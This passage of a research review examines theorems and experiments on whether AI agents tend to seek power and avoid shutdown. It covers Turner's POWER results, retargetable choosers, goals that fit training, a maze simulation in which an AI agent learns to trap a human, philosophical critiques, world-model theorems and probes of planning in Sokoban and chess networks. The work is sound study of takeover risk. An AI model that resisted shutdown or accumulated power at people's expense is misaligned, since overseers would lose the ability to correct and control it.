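| Near 1 | 75% |

A very short-sighted agent compares only the next reward from each option, and either is equally likely to be higher. A very far-sighted agent compares the four final states, and shutdown is the best of them only a quarter of the time. The environment, the possible goals and the agent's competence are the same in every row, so the difference comes entirely from the time horizon.

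When γ is near 1, the result doesn't depend on the uniform distribution. Any four different rewards can be assigned to shutdown and the three end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and an end state gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues use such rearrangements, called permutations, in their proofs. If a reward function favours shutdown, swapping shutdown's reward with that of an end state produces a function that favours the hub. Turner and colleagues count an option as better for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour the option as favour the alternative.

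"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that a state has more POWER than another, in this sense, if its options contain a copy of the other's, and that actions leading to more options tend to be optimal. For these results to hold at every γ, the copied options must match step for step. The hub's options don't match, because its end states are one step further away than shutdown. For an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward (γ approaching 1), it is enough that the hub leads to more end states.

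### What an optimal policy presupposes

These theorems include no assumption about planning, and as with Russell's robot, any process could produce the optimal policy. In the hub example, two written rules could be enough: "from the start, go to the hub" and "from the hub, go to the second end state". A machine that followed them would be optimal for many reward functions without simulating anything. The theorems therefore don't support the claim that power-seeking requires planning.

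An optimal policy has to fit the facts about its environment. Except by luck, an agent will have such a policy only if the agent or its designer has learned where its actions lead, or if training has built that information into the policy. Turner and colleagues discuss this problem in an appendix. By their definition, everyone has the power to win the lottery, because for any given person there is a policy that picks the winning ticket. A more realistic definition would use the best policy the agent knows about, rather than the best possible one.

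One example has two rooms, each with a huge number of buttons. In the left room, half the buttons lead to one end state and half to another. In the right room, one button leads to a third end state, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. An agent that knows what every button does has more power in the right room, because it can choose among three end states there and only two in the left room. An agent that has learned by pressing buttons at random will almost certainly have missed the two rare buttons, so it has more power in the left room, where it knows how to reach two end states instead of one.

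With uniform rewards, the agent's power at the start is 1/2 when it knows nothing, 3/4 when it knows how to reach three of the five end states, and 5/6 when it knows how to reach all five. Knowledge therefore affects both how much power an agent has and where it should go to get more, much as the world-model view predicts. But the agent could store this knowledge as a list of which buttons had worked. A separate theorem addresses whether a widely competent agent needs a world model.

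Even for an agent with perfect knowledge, the action that brings more power isn't always the best one. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the second action is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions. This can happen because POWER averages the amount of reward available, while the share of reward functions counts how often an action is optimal, by however small a margin. Turner and colleagues also caution that the theorems apply to finite worlds that the agent can observe completely, and that learned policies are rarely optimal.

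### Choosers that don't optimise

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement that the policy be optimal. It illustrates its theorem with a position in the video game Pac-Man that has three possible outcomes: a ghost kills Pac-Man, he eats an apple, or he eats a cherry. Suppose these are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The table shows how likely various choosers are to pick death, depending on what death is worth.

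| How Pac-Man chooses | Death is worth 10 | Death is worth 5 | Death is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the highest value | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Takes the lowest value | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Favours higher values, with some randomness | 99.3% | 0.7% | Almost 0% |
| Takes anything worth at least 3 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Picks at random | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Always picks death | 100% | 100% | 100% |

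Each column covers two of the six ways of assigning the values. Only the chooser that always picks death favours death in more columns than it favours survival. Even a chooser that tries to do as badly as possible usually survives, because death is the worst of the three outcomes in only a third of the assignments.

What these choosers have in common is that they are *retargetable*. A chooser has settings θ, such as the values in the example, and *p* gives the probability of each result. It is retargetable from death to survival if there is a rearrangement φ of the settings such that, for every θ,

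$$p(\text{death}\mid\theta) > p(\text{survival}\mid\theta) \;\Rightarrow\; p(\text{death}\mid\phi\theta) < p(\text{survival}\mid\phi\theta)$$

If *n* rearrangements each turn any setting that favours death into one that favours survival, and no two of them ever produce the same setting, then settings that favour survival outnumber those that favour death by at least *n* to one. Here *n* is 2, because death can swap values with the apple or the cherry. The theorem covers any chooser whose decisions depend only on the expected utilities of its options, but not one that picks death whatever its settings.

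The chooser that picks at random survives two times out of three, but only because most of its options lead to survival. This isn't instrumental power-seeking, because the chooser doesn't pick survival for its usefulness. The theorem applies so widely partly because it doesn't depend on why an agent ends up with more power.

However, it matters what the agent can choose between. Turner and Tadepalli point out that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a randomly chosen destination. In a game with five possible moves, four of which lead to death, an agent that is retargetable over *moves* will usually die, because most settings favour a fatal move. But an agent that is retargetable over distant *outcomes* will usually survive, because most outcomes require being alive. The theorem therefore predicts survival only for an agent that can steer towards distant outcomes.

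Turner and Tadepalli's main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects items and avoids traps. DQN, a model-free system from Google DeepMind, never learned to leave the first room. Suppose an agent gets a reward for each item it holds at the end, with a key in the first room and a sword a few rooms away. Swapping the values of the key and sword doesn't change what DQN does, but it can make a better explorer leave the room, because that agent can find the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect the same of Go-Explore, a later system that can remember how to return to places it has found, and of sufficiently powerful planning algorithms. An agent can therefore reach distant outcomes through either planning or thorough exploration.

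In these examples, only the training process has to be retargetable. The finished agent could follow a rigid habit, provided that training with a different reward would have produced a different habit. Turner and Tadepalli prove that even a very simple learner is retargetable. It tries each of the five opening moves in Montezuma's Revenge, records the rewards and then repeats the best move. Settings under which it learns one of four particular moves outnumber those under which it learns the fifth by at least four to one. This learner doesn't need to simulate anything, but it only chooses the next move.

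Turner and Tadepalli are themselves wary of treating a reward function as a description of a trained agent's goals. They cite Turner's argument that reward changes a network during training but doesn't guarantee that the network will pursue reward in new situations. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), also extends the theorems to policies that fall short of optimal by a limited amount.

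### Goals that fit the training

Training rules out many goals, so real agents' goals aren't drawn at random from all possible goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore consider only goals that fit an agent's training. A goal fits if everything the agent learned to do in the situations it met in training was optimal for that goal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" both fit. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

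Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and from which it can't reach any state it met in training. The rewards of the new states have no effect on how well a goal fits the training, so permuting them produces other goals that fit equally well. Shutdown gives its reward only once, but the agent can collect the reward of some other states repeatedly. The expected discounted number of visits to such a state is

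$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{1}(\text{the agent is there at step } t)\right]$$

If *V* is greater than 1, swapping that state's reward with shutdown's turns any goal that favours shutdown into one that favours avoiding it. If *n* states meet this condition, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that fit the training favour avoiding shutdown.

A longer horizon brings more states into the count. If the agent takes ten steps to reach a state and can then stay there, *V* is γ<sup>9</sup>/(1 − γ), which is 0.13 at γ = 0.7 and 3.9 at γ = 0.9. The state starts to count when γ is about 0.82.

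The results also depend heavily on how the model represents shutdown. In the hub example, shutdown gives its reward at every step, and 27.5% of reward functions favour it at γ = 0.9. If it gave its reward only once, about one in 14,600 would. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative, which excludes cases like the AIXI-like agent that gained by stopping.

This theorem assumes that the agent learns a goal in training and then makes the best choice for it in a place it has never been. A cleaning robot that works from a table of learned values would have no useful values for states it had never visited, so its behaviour there could be arbitrary. To choose well, it would need knowledge that carries over to the new place, and probably some way to work out what unfamiliar actions would do. Planning isn't a stated assumption of the theorem, but it is the most obvious way to meet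 this requirement.

Krakovna and Kramar make simplifying assumptions, including that the agent learns a goal and that training selects this goal at random from those that fit its training. They would like to see research on how likely these assumptions are to hold.

### A longer horizon in a maze

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, simulated two agents with different goals sharing a 31-cell maze. One agent represented a human and the other a powerful AI. The human agent first learned the best policies for a range of reward functions. The AI agent then learned the best policies for its own, unrelated reward functions while the human's policies stayed fixed. Harris and simonsdsuo calculated each agent's POWER for every combination of the agents' positions.

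At γ = 0.1 the AI had the most POWER at local junctions, where it had many moves available. At γ = 0.99 it had more in central positions, from which it could reach the rest of the maze quickly. Harris and simonsdsuo then added a rule that the agents could not occupy the same cell, so one could block the other. The far-sighted AI now had the most POWER in positions that let it trap the human in a dead-end corridor. The researchers were surprised that this advantage appeared fairly abruptly as γ rose above about 0.9.

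The maze was the same at every γ and the AI always learned the best policy, so the blocking positions gained value because the AI cared about more distant rewards, not because it knew more or planned better. This is good evidence that time horizon matters separately from the other abilities, though only in a toy world. Harris and simonsdsuo published no data on how abruptly the advantage appeared. POWER measures how useful a position would be on average, not how often the AI actually trapped the human.

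They also measured the correlation between the two agents' POWER, to see how far positions that were good for one agent were bad for the other. A correlation of −1 would mean that the agents' POWER always moved in opposite directions, and 0 would mean no such relationship.

| Time horizon | Agents can share a cell | Agents can block each other |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| γ = 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

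All four correlations are negative, even though the agents' goals were unrelated. Looking further ahead reduced the conflict when the agents could share a cell, and left the correlation unchanged when they could block each other. The blocking rule reduced conflict between the short-sighted agents by giving both a reason to keep their distance, but it gave the far-sighted AI a way to gain at the human's expense.

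### What follows from rationality alone

The theorems about Markov decision processes depend on rewards that add up over time. Some philosophers have asked about rational agents more generally. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers an agent with randomly selected desires and finds that instrumental rationality biases it towards choices that leave less to chance and preserve its desires. According to Thorstad's account of Gallow's work, the agent may also tend to keep its options open.

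These biases don't amount to a drive to take power from people. Gallow argues that disempowering humanity could even leave an AI with fewer options, because it would have fewer agents to interact with. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the bias towards preserving desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

Gallow also warns that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power just means being able to pursue one's ends effectively and at no cost, then of course it is useful. Tarsney tries to avoid this by defining power without reference to the agent's own goals. An agent has more power, on this approach, if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or make a wider range of outcomes likely. Tarsney then asks what an agent would choose if it maximised expected utility and nobody knew its goals, and distinguishes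 three strengths of convergence:

| Convergence | Compared with the alternative, an agent with random goals chooses the option |
|---|---|
| Weak | At least as often |
| Strict | More often |
| Absolute | With probability 1 |

If one option offers everything another does plus something extra, convergence on it is strict, because some agents will want the extra and no agent loses by having it available. If an option extends what an agent can do in every direction, as more money or computing power might approximately do, convergence is absolute. Agents would then accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to get that option, so the result is about more than the meaning of "power".

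Real choices usually involve giving something up. For example, the hub offers more final states than shutdown, but they are different ones. For options like these, Tarsney's general result guarantees only weak convergence, although three-quarters of goals favour the hub in this example.

Some pairs of options can't be ranked. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets an agent rule out any one of them and makes the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent that would be happy with anything except one terrible outcome should take the first option, which gives it a 100% chance of being satisfied instead of 5/6. An agent that wants only one particular outcome should take the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Predicting which kind of power an agent will choose therefore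 requires knowing something about its goals.

The problem disappears if an option gives the agent *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No option can be better than that for any goal, and being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty is almost as good. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more informative about an AI with a good chance of near-absolute power than about one among many competitors. When even the most powerful agents can't expect to get close to absolute power, seeking power usually carries risks and rules out other attractive things, such as a quiet life. Carlsmith similarly concluded that the case for AI takeover depends a lot on takeover being easy.

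An agent can have absolute power in this sense without reducing anyone else's power. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all like the same toppings, but they are so meek that any of them would accept whatever another suggested, so each friend has absolute power over the pizza. One agent's power limits another's only when they want different things and won't defer to each other.

Tarsney's agents choose between options by the expected utility of everything those options make possible later, and they expect to go on choosing well. The results depend only on which choices an agent makes, so they would also hold for an agent that made the same choices out of habit rather than by planning. In practice, habit is unlikely to produce the same choices for every possible decision, so the more situations the results are supposed to cover, the more likely it is that an agent they apply to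 can work out consequences.

### From most goals to a particular agent

Thorstad's objections are about what the theorems imply for real AI systems. The argument that AI will cause a catastrophe depends on what Thorstad calls *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, the claim that many agents will pursue certain useful things to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. This is stronger than Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents will pursue those things at all.

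An agent has more POWER when it is better placed to achieve its goals, even if those goals are harmless. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents will accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they acknowledge that they don't yet understand formally when agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others. The maze simulations provide a little support for the conjecture, since agents with unrelated goals came into conflict there, but those agents could do hardly anything except move around and get in each other's way.

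Thorstad also questions whether counting options is a sensible way to predict behaviour. In the *Dreamland problem*, engineers replace shutdown with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent can move freely between these states but can never leave, and it does only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the hub example, nine dream states would make three-quarters of reward functions favour Dreamland when γ is near 1, provided the agent can stay in whichever one has the highest reward.

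If real agents behaved like this, engineers could avoid the danger by giving them a Dreamland. If they wouldn't behave like this, because a sensible agent would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another, then the number of states isn't what matters. Thorstad thinks this second response has considerable merit, but that it also undermines the reasoning about shutdown.

One could defend the theorems by assuming that most useful goals concern the outside world. An agent that runs a factory, for example, cares about differences between factories but not between sheep, so the outside world offers it more options that matter. This is plausible, but the permutation argument was supposed to work without assumptions about which goals agents will have.

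Thorstad's most basic objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on permutations of them. Suppose Thorstad can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of permutations that favour a crime without making him any more likely to commit one. Similarly, the fact that most permutations of an AI's values favour avoiding shutdown doesn't show that the AI was likely to end up with such values.

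Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They note that some reward functions are more likely than others because designers usually try to specify a good one, but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem comes closer to answering the objection, because it permutes only the rewards of states the agent never met in training. But Thorstad's point applies to those states too. A person who has learned not to rob old ladies doesn't have to learn it again on every new street, and an intelligent AI might likewise extend its values sensibly to new situations. The CoinRun agent shows that this can fail, though it was much simpler than a language model.

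Tarsney replies that the exact odds may not matter much, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power should worry people. But he also says he has given no argument for treating the goals of real AI systems as random. Without such an argument, the theorems can't establish that the chance is 50%.

The permutation argument also implies that abilities alone don't determine whether an agent seeks power. In the hub example with γ near 1, every agent knows its world perfectly, chooses perfectly and looks as far ahead as possible. A quarter of them still go straight to shutdown because it gives them the highest reward.

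## Whether long-range competence already requires a world model

The power-seeking theorems don't specify how an optimal policy comes to fit its environment, so the policy might be just a long list of habits. If such a list could make an AI good at every kind of long task, the AI could seek power skilfully without general information about how its world works. If no such list could, some combinations of the four abilities would be impossible, and part of the dispute between the planning view and the world-model view would be about systems that can't exist.

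### Brooks and the good regulator

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the best-known case against internal models in his 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation". He argued that the world is its own best model. A robot can check whether a door is open by looking at it, which gives more current information than any map. On this account, intelligent behaviour comes from a loop of sensing and acting, with no stored description of the world.

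According to *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, Brooks later remarked that critics often read the paper as advocating "absolutely no representation". He mainly objected to the kind of model that traditional AI research took for granted, an objective inventory of separate things that the system identifies and tracks over time. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) accept that model-free agents able to handle many different tasks have largely supported his view, but they prove that he was wrong about how much representation one important class of agents can do without.

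An older theorem seemed to have refuted Brooks in advance. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, considered regulators, which are devices such as thermostats that keep an outcome steady. In their proof, the regulator sees the state of a system, *S*, and makes a response, *R*. Together *S* and *R* determine the outcome, *Z*. The best regulators are those that minimise the entropy of the outcome,

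$$H(Z) = -\sum_k p(z_k)\log p(z_k)$$

which means that they make it as predictable as possible.

A thermostat might turn on the heating on some days but not on others that are equally cold, leaving the room at different temperatures. It could make the temperature more predictable by always choosing the response that leads to the more common temperature. The best regulators therefore never mix responses that lead to different outcomes. Choosing at random between responses that lead to the same outcome adds needless complexity, so the simplest of the best regulators has one fixed response to each state of the system.

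The theorem proves only this, and Conant and Ashby call the fixed rule a "model". But *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) points out that the rule may prescribe the same response to every state. Few people would call that a model of anything. A thermostat that reliably heated the room to 350°F would also count as a good regulator, since the result is perfectly predictable. Because the regulator observes the system's state directly, it doesn't need to reconstruct it. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) thought Conant and Ashby's paper might have "the most misleading title and summary" of any he had seen in mathematics.

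Wentworth's repair adds conditions under which a regulator does need a model. The regulator must decide optimally, receive its information in two batches, store as little as it can and be one that might face a rich enough variety of tasks. Wentworth proves that what such a regulator stores has to be equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the possible states of the system. A scout who surveys a valley before the commander has decided whether to farm, cross or defend it is in a similar position. Each decision depends on different facts, so the shortest report that serves them all contains everything the survey revealed that could matter to any of them, and nothing else.

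In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) instead drop most of the old assumptions and prove that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to its sensors. But the observer supplies part of the interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial. Brooks's robots could therefore satisfy this theorem without containing anything that predicts the effects of their actions.

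### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues also rely on a variety of tasks, but they start from how well the agent performs, without assuming that it stores anything.

Richens and colleagues define a world model strictly, as an estimate, with a known limit on its error, of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Anyone who has these probabilities can simulate the environment. Zhu (2026) observes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the term is still loosely defined. It covers everything from learned simulators to networks that generate observations and actions together.

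The agents in the theorem accept goals as instructions. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen eventually and then turning on the dishwasher in the next step. Its *depth*, *n*, is the number of subgoals. A goal may also offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot can either repair a machine or find an engineer. The agent can be imperfect, but its *failure rate*, δ, limits how far it falls short of the best possible policy. If that policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.1 achieves it at least 72% of the time.

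Either-or goals are what give the agent's knowledge away. Suppose a researcher wants to find out *P*, the chance that a lift arrives in the next step when a robot presses the call button. The researcher tells the robot to press the button ten times and gives it two ways to succeed. It can turn on a green light first, and then succeed if the lift comes at most *r* times, or it can turn on a red light first, and then succeed if the lift comes more than *r* times. If the lift really comes 70% of the time, the robot's chances are as follows:

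| *r* | Success after a green light | Success after a red light | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Red |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Red |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Green |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Green |

A robot that chooses well switches from red to green at *r* = 7. If the lift came only 40% of the time, the robot would switch at *r* = 4. The researcher can therefore estimate *P* from the lights, without opening up the robot or watching the lift.

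Mistakes make the estimate less precise. At a δ of 0.1, the robot still has to switch at 7, because the wrong light at 6 or 7 would reduce its chance of success by more than a third. At a δ of 0.5, either light is good enough at both 6 and 7, so the switch could come anywhere from 6 to 8. Asking for more presses makes the estimate more precise again.

Richens and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm that works for every state, action and result. They proved that its estimate of *P* is wrong by at most

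$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an event with a true probability of 0.5, the limits are:

| Goal depth *n* | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 51 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 501 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The error bound of 0.71 is uninformative, because guessing 0.5 for any probability is never wrong by more than 0.5. But the last row shows that even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as it could must contain fairly accurate information about its world, provided it achieves that rate on every goal with hundreds of subgoals. Richens and colleagues conclude that no training method can produce an agent that generalises to long tasks without also teaching it a world model.

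The limit is much looser for rare events, relative to their probability. If *P* is 0.001, at a depth of 501 and a δ of 0.1, the error can be about 0.002, twice the probability. The agent might treat a one-in-a-thousand event as impossible and still be as competent as the theorem requires. Attempts to switch a system off might well be that rare, so a broadly capable system would not necessarily have learned what they lead to.

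### A small world and a short horizon

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the algorithm in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random actions and their results, and agents trained on longer records could handle deeper goals. None of these agents met the theorem's conditions, because at every depth each agent failed completely at some goals. Its worst-case δ was therefore 1, and the formula gave no guarantee.

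The algorithm still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The researchers rated each agent by the greatest goal depth at which its average shortfall stayed within 4%. The error fell roughly as that depth to the power −1/2, so the algorithm recovered a model about twice as accurate from an agent that could handle goals four times as deep. This suggests that an agent only has to perform well on average for the algorithm to recover a model from it, although the test world had 20 states and was far simpler than an office or the internet.

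Myopic agents, whose goals depend only on what happens immediately after their first action, don't need a model of this kind. If a robot's goal is for the lift to come immediately and there are two call buttons, it only needs to know which button is more likely to work. It would press the same button whether the chances were 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that, in general, nobody can recover even a rough estimate of the transition probabilities from an optimal myopic agent's policy.

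Depth is the number of subgoals in a goal. It is separate from the time horizon set by the discount factor γ, which plays no part in these theorems. "Eventually reach the top floor" has a depth of 1, even if it takes a thousand steps. Neither result covers a robot with only that goal, because the main theorem needs at least two subgoals and the result about myopic agents applies only to immediate ones.

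### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem applies to agents that can pursue any of a large set of goals on request. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents had only one goal, as does a robot that has learned to carry a spare battery on its cleaning round. Such systems can gain power by habit without containing a general world model. But the theorem rules out the idea that a large enough collection of habits could match a planner on every long task without containing any information about how the world works.

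It also assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other. This excludes worlds with permanent shutdown, including the example with the hub and four end states. The proofs about which goals favour avoiding shutdown therefore apply to different worlds from the proofs about what competent agents must have learned, so we can't simply combine them.

Most importantly for the planning view, the theorem shows that the information exists but not that the agent uses it to plan. Richens and colleagues say so explicitly. The robot at the lift could have memorised the right light for each *r* without ever simulating the lift, and its choices would reveal *P* just as well.

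Their proof also requires a world that the agent can observe completely and a policy with no randomness. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both requirements. A robot that chose its light by tossing a coin would succeed at least half as often as the best policy, whatever *P* was, so we couldn't infer *P* from its choices. Cifuentes proves that an agent with a δ below 0.5 has to favour the better light whenever one is much better than the other. We can therefore still estimate *P* from its choices, though less accurately than for an agent that never acts at random.

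The result about observation is stranger, because it holds even if every place looks the same to the agent. Such a robot couldn't tell whether it was at the lift, but the theorem doesn't penalise slowness, so it could wander and press things at random until it had pressed the call button ten times. It needs knowledge only to choose between the two lights, and it could succeed without ever learning that it had.

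Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if slower success counted for less, as with a discount factor below 1. The result also depends on defining goals by the true state of the world. An agent that only had to achieve certain observations might not need to know the real probabilities. The extension makes it clearer that the theorem measures knowledge of the probabilities rather than skill at navigation.

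Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for an agent that doesn't randomise. Suppose the robot would rather bet on seven arrivals in a row than on a single failure, but would rather bet on the failure than on eight arrivals. Then *P*<sup>7</sup> is greater than 1 − *P*, which is greater than *P*<sup>8</sup>, so *P* must lie between about 0.797 and 0.812. With comparisons like these, the error shrinks in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*, which is faster than in the original theorem. A model can therefore be recovered from the choices of an agent that is competent at far fewer things.

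### New goals and new environments

An agent may also have to cope with changes in the world itself. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent which keeps performing well across a large enough set of such changes must have learned an approximate *causal* model, one that represents what causes what. The better the agent performs, the more accurate its model must be, and an optimal agent's model must be exact.

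Richens and colleagues use an abstract example to show that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one. For a concrete example of the same sort, suppose a light comes on and a bell rings whenever a lift arrives. A robot that has learned how often this happens can pursue any goal involving the light and the bell without knowing which one triggers the other. But if somebody cuts the wire to the bell, the robot needs to know, because the light will also stop working if the bell triggers it.

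The spare-battery robots failed this kind of test when the route to power changed. A system that kept seeking power effectively after one such change might have been lucky or have seen something similar in training. If it stayed effective across a very wide range of changes, the theorem would give strong reason to think it had a causal model.

This weakens one version of the world-model view. Any system that is broadly competent over long tasks must contain a good deal of information about its world, so having a world model can't explain why some of these systems seek power and others don't. A version about what the model contains survives, because the theorems allow competent systems' world models to differ on rare events and on anything outside the goals the systems can handle. For example, a system that was competent at every goal involving its own off-switch would have to contain information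 about how the switch worked, but one that was only good at ordinary office tasks might not.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Experiments are needed to tell whether trained networks use such information to plan. The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle that Weber and colleagues used for their imagination-augmented agents. The theorem does not cover this game, because a box pushed into a corner can never come out.

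In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez and colleagues (2019) used model-free reinforcement learning to train a network to play Sokoban, without giving it a planner or a model of the game. The network, called a DRC, has a memory laid out like the board, and its best-known version runs three rounds of computation before each move. It played well on unfamiliar levels and solved more of them when given extra time to compute before its first move. Guez and colleagues took this as a sign that it was planning, but the behaviour alone couldn't establish that, because a network might use extra time in some other way.

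Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network of this type using *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers trained to predict one fact from a network's activations. For every square on the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would step onto the square, and from which side. The probes did far better than similar classifiers given only the board.

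When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. During the first few moves, several routes grew at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Sometimes the network first laid out an obvious route that didn't work, then replaced it with a longer one. With five idle steps at the start, the predictions steadily came closer to what the agent eventually did.

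A probe can pick up information that a network contains but never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the routes encoded in the agent's activations. They built levels with a short and a long route to the solution, where the agent normally took the short one. They then altered its activations so that the squares on the short route read as "never" and the start of the long route pointed away from the short one. If the network was using the encoded routes, the agent should then solve the level by the long route. As a control, they made random changes of similar size. The table shows how often the agent took the long route when they altered each of the network's three layers.

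| What they altered | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Random change, same levels | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| The route of a box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Random change, same levels | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The network also began to benefit from extra time at about the point in training when its routes became easy to read, as expected if it was using the time to improve them.

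Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied the same kind of network on much harder levels. Their probe for boxes predicted pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. When they altered one step of the plan for a box, the agent pushed the box in the new direction 49% of the time. It tended not to when the push would obviously get the box stuck. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted success in any one of them, the figure rose to 82.5%. Altering the agent's own direction worked only 7% of the time, far less often than in the levels that Bush and colleagues had designed by hand. On hard levels, then, the plan for the boxes seems to guide the network much more than the plan for its own steps.

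When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped interfering, the network usually worked out a better plan and followed it. It had also learned, without being programmed to, to walk in circles, which gave it more time to plan. It often did this at the start of a level, before making a push it couldn't undo, and its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. On levels where a wrong first push can make the puzzle unsolvable, the network tended to make that push about four steps too early, and six extra steps of computation prevented the mistake.

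### Does the network compare plans?

Planning in the strict sense also involves comparing several courses of action, and the two teams disagree about whether the network does this. Bush and colleagues treat the abandoned routes as evidence that the network evaluates its plans, and say it searches from both ends of the problem at once. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for activations that encode how good each plan is and found none. They also found no link between how much extra time helped on a level and how many positions a standard search algorithm had to examine there. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several complete plans and pick the best.

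Both could be largely right. A network can improve a single plan by extending it where it works and erasing it where it hits a wall. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a later analysis of the network's weights, gives some support for this. It describes the stored plans as paths and traces how small blocks of weights, called kernels, extend them. To extend a path correctly, those weights must carry some information about where a pushed box ends up, which is part of a world model. There is therefore strong evidence that the network forms and follows plans, but the evidence that it weighs one plan against another consists mainly of suggestive examples.

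These experiments bear on the disagreement between Garfinkel and Carlsmith about whether a feedforward network can plan. The DRC isn't feedforward, because it repeatedly processes its own memory. But both teams also examined a ResNet, which is feedforward, and found plans in it that affected its moves. This supports Carlsmith's view, at least for small puzzles. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

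Developers can't rule out planning by choosing a model-free method or leaving out a planner. The plans in these networks never extend beyond the board, so like AlphaGo's, they pose no threat. Language models may also do *latent planning*, in which a plan for a text exists in a network's activations before any of the text appears in the output.

### Chess without search

Jenner and colleagues (2024) found something similar in chess. They studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, with the program's usual search through possible moves turned off. In positions with one clearly best line of play, a simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Interfering with the activations for the squares of future moves also had an unusually large effect on the network's choice. As Bush and colleagues point out, this is evidence of look-ahead in particular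 positions, and Jenner and colleagues did not test for a wider ability to plan.

A different chess experiment appears to support the opposite conclusion. Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, trained a network with 270 million parameters on 10 million games in which Stockfish had scored the moves. To play, the network scored each legal move and the program chose the best, without any search. It reached a rating of 2895, about grandmaster level, in fast games against people on the website Lichess. A program can evidently play chess well without explicit search, even though looking ahead matters a great deal in the game.

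But "without search" describes the program around the network, and Jenner and colleagues' results show that a network may look ahead internally when the program doesn't. Ruoss and colleagues didn't examine the activations, so their network might do so too. The network also learned from ratings that Stockfish had produced through an enormous amount of search, looking many moves ahead. Training compressed the results of that planning into quick judgements, much as Dreamer's policy learns from imagined rollouts. An AI could in principle learn to gain power in the same way, from the choices of a system that had planned, and then do it with little or no planning of its own.

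## Whether a system can model the world without seeking power

Richens and colleagues proved that an agent competent at a wide enough range of long tasks must contain a world model. Nobody has proved the converse, that a system with a good enough world model must be an agent. If the converse is false, people might be able to build a system that modelled disease or computer security better than any expert but had no tendency to seek power.

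### Red cars and blue cars

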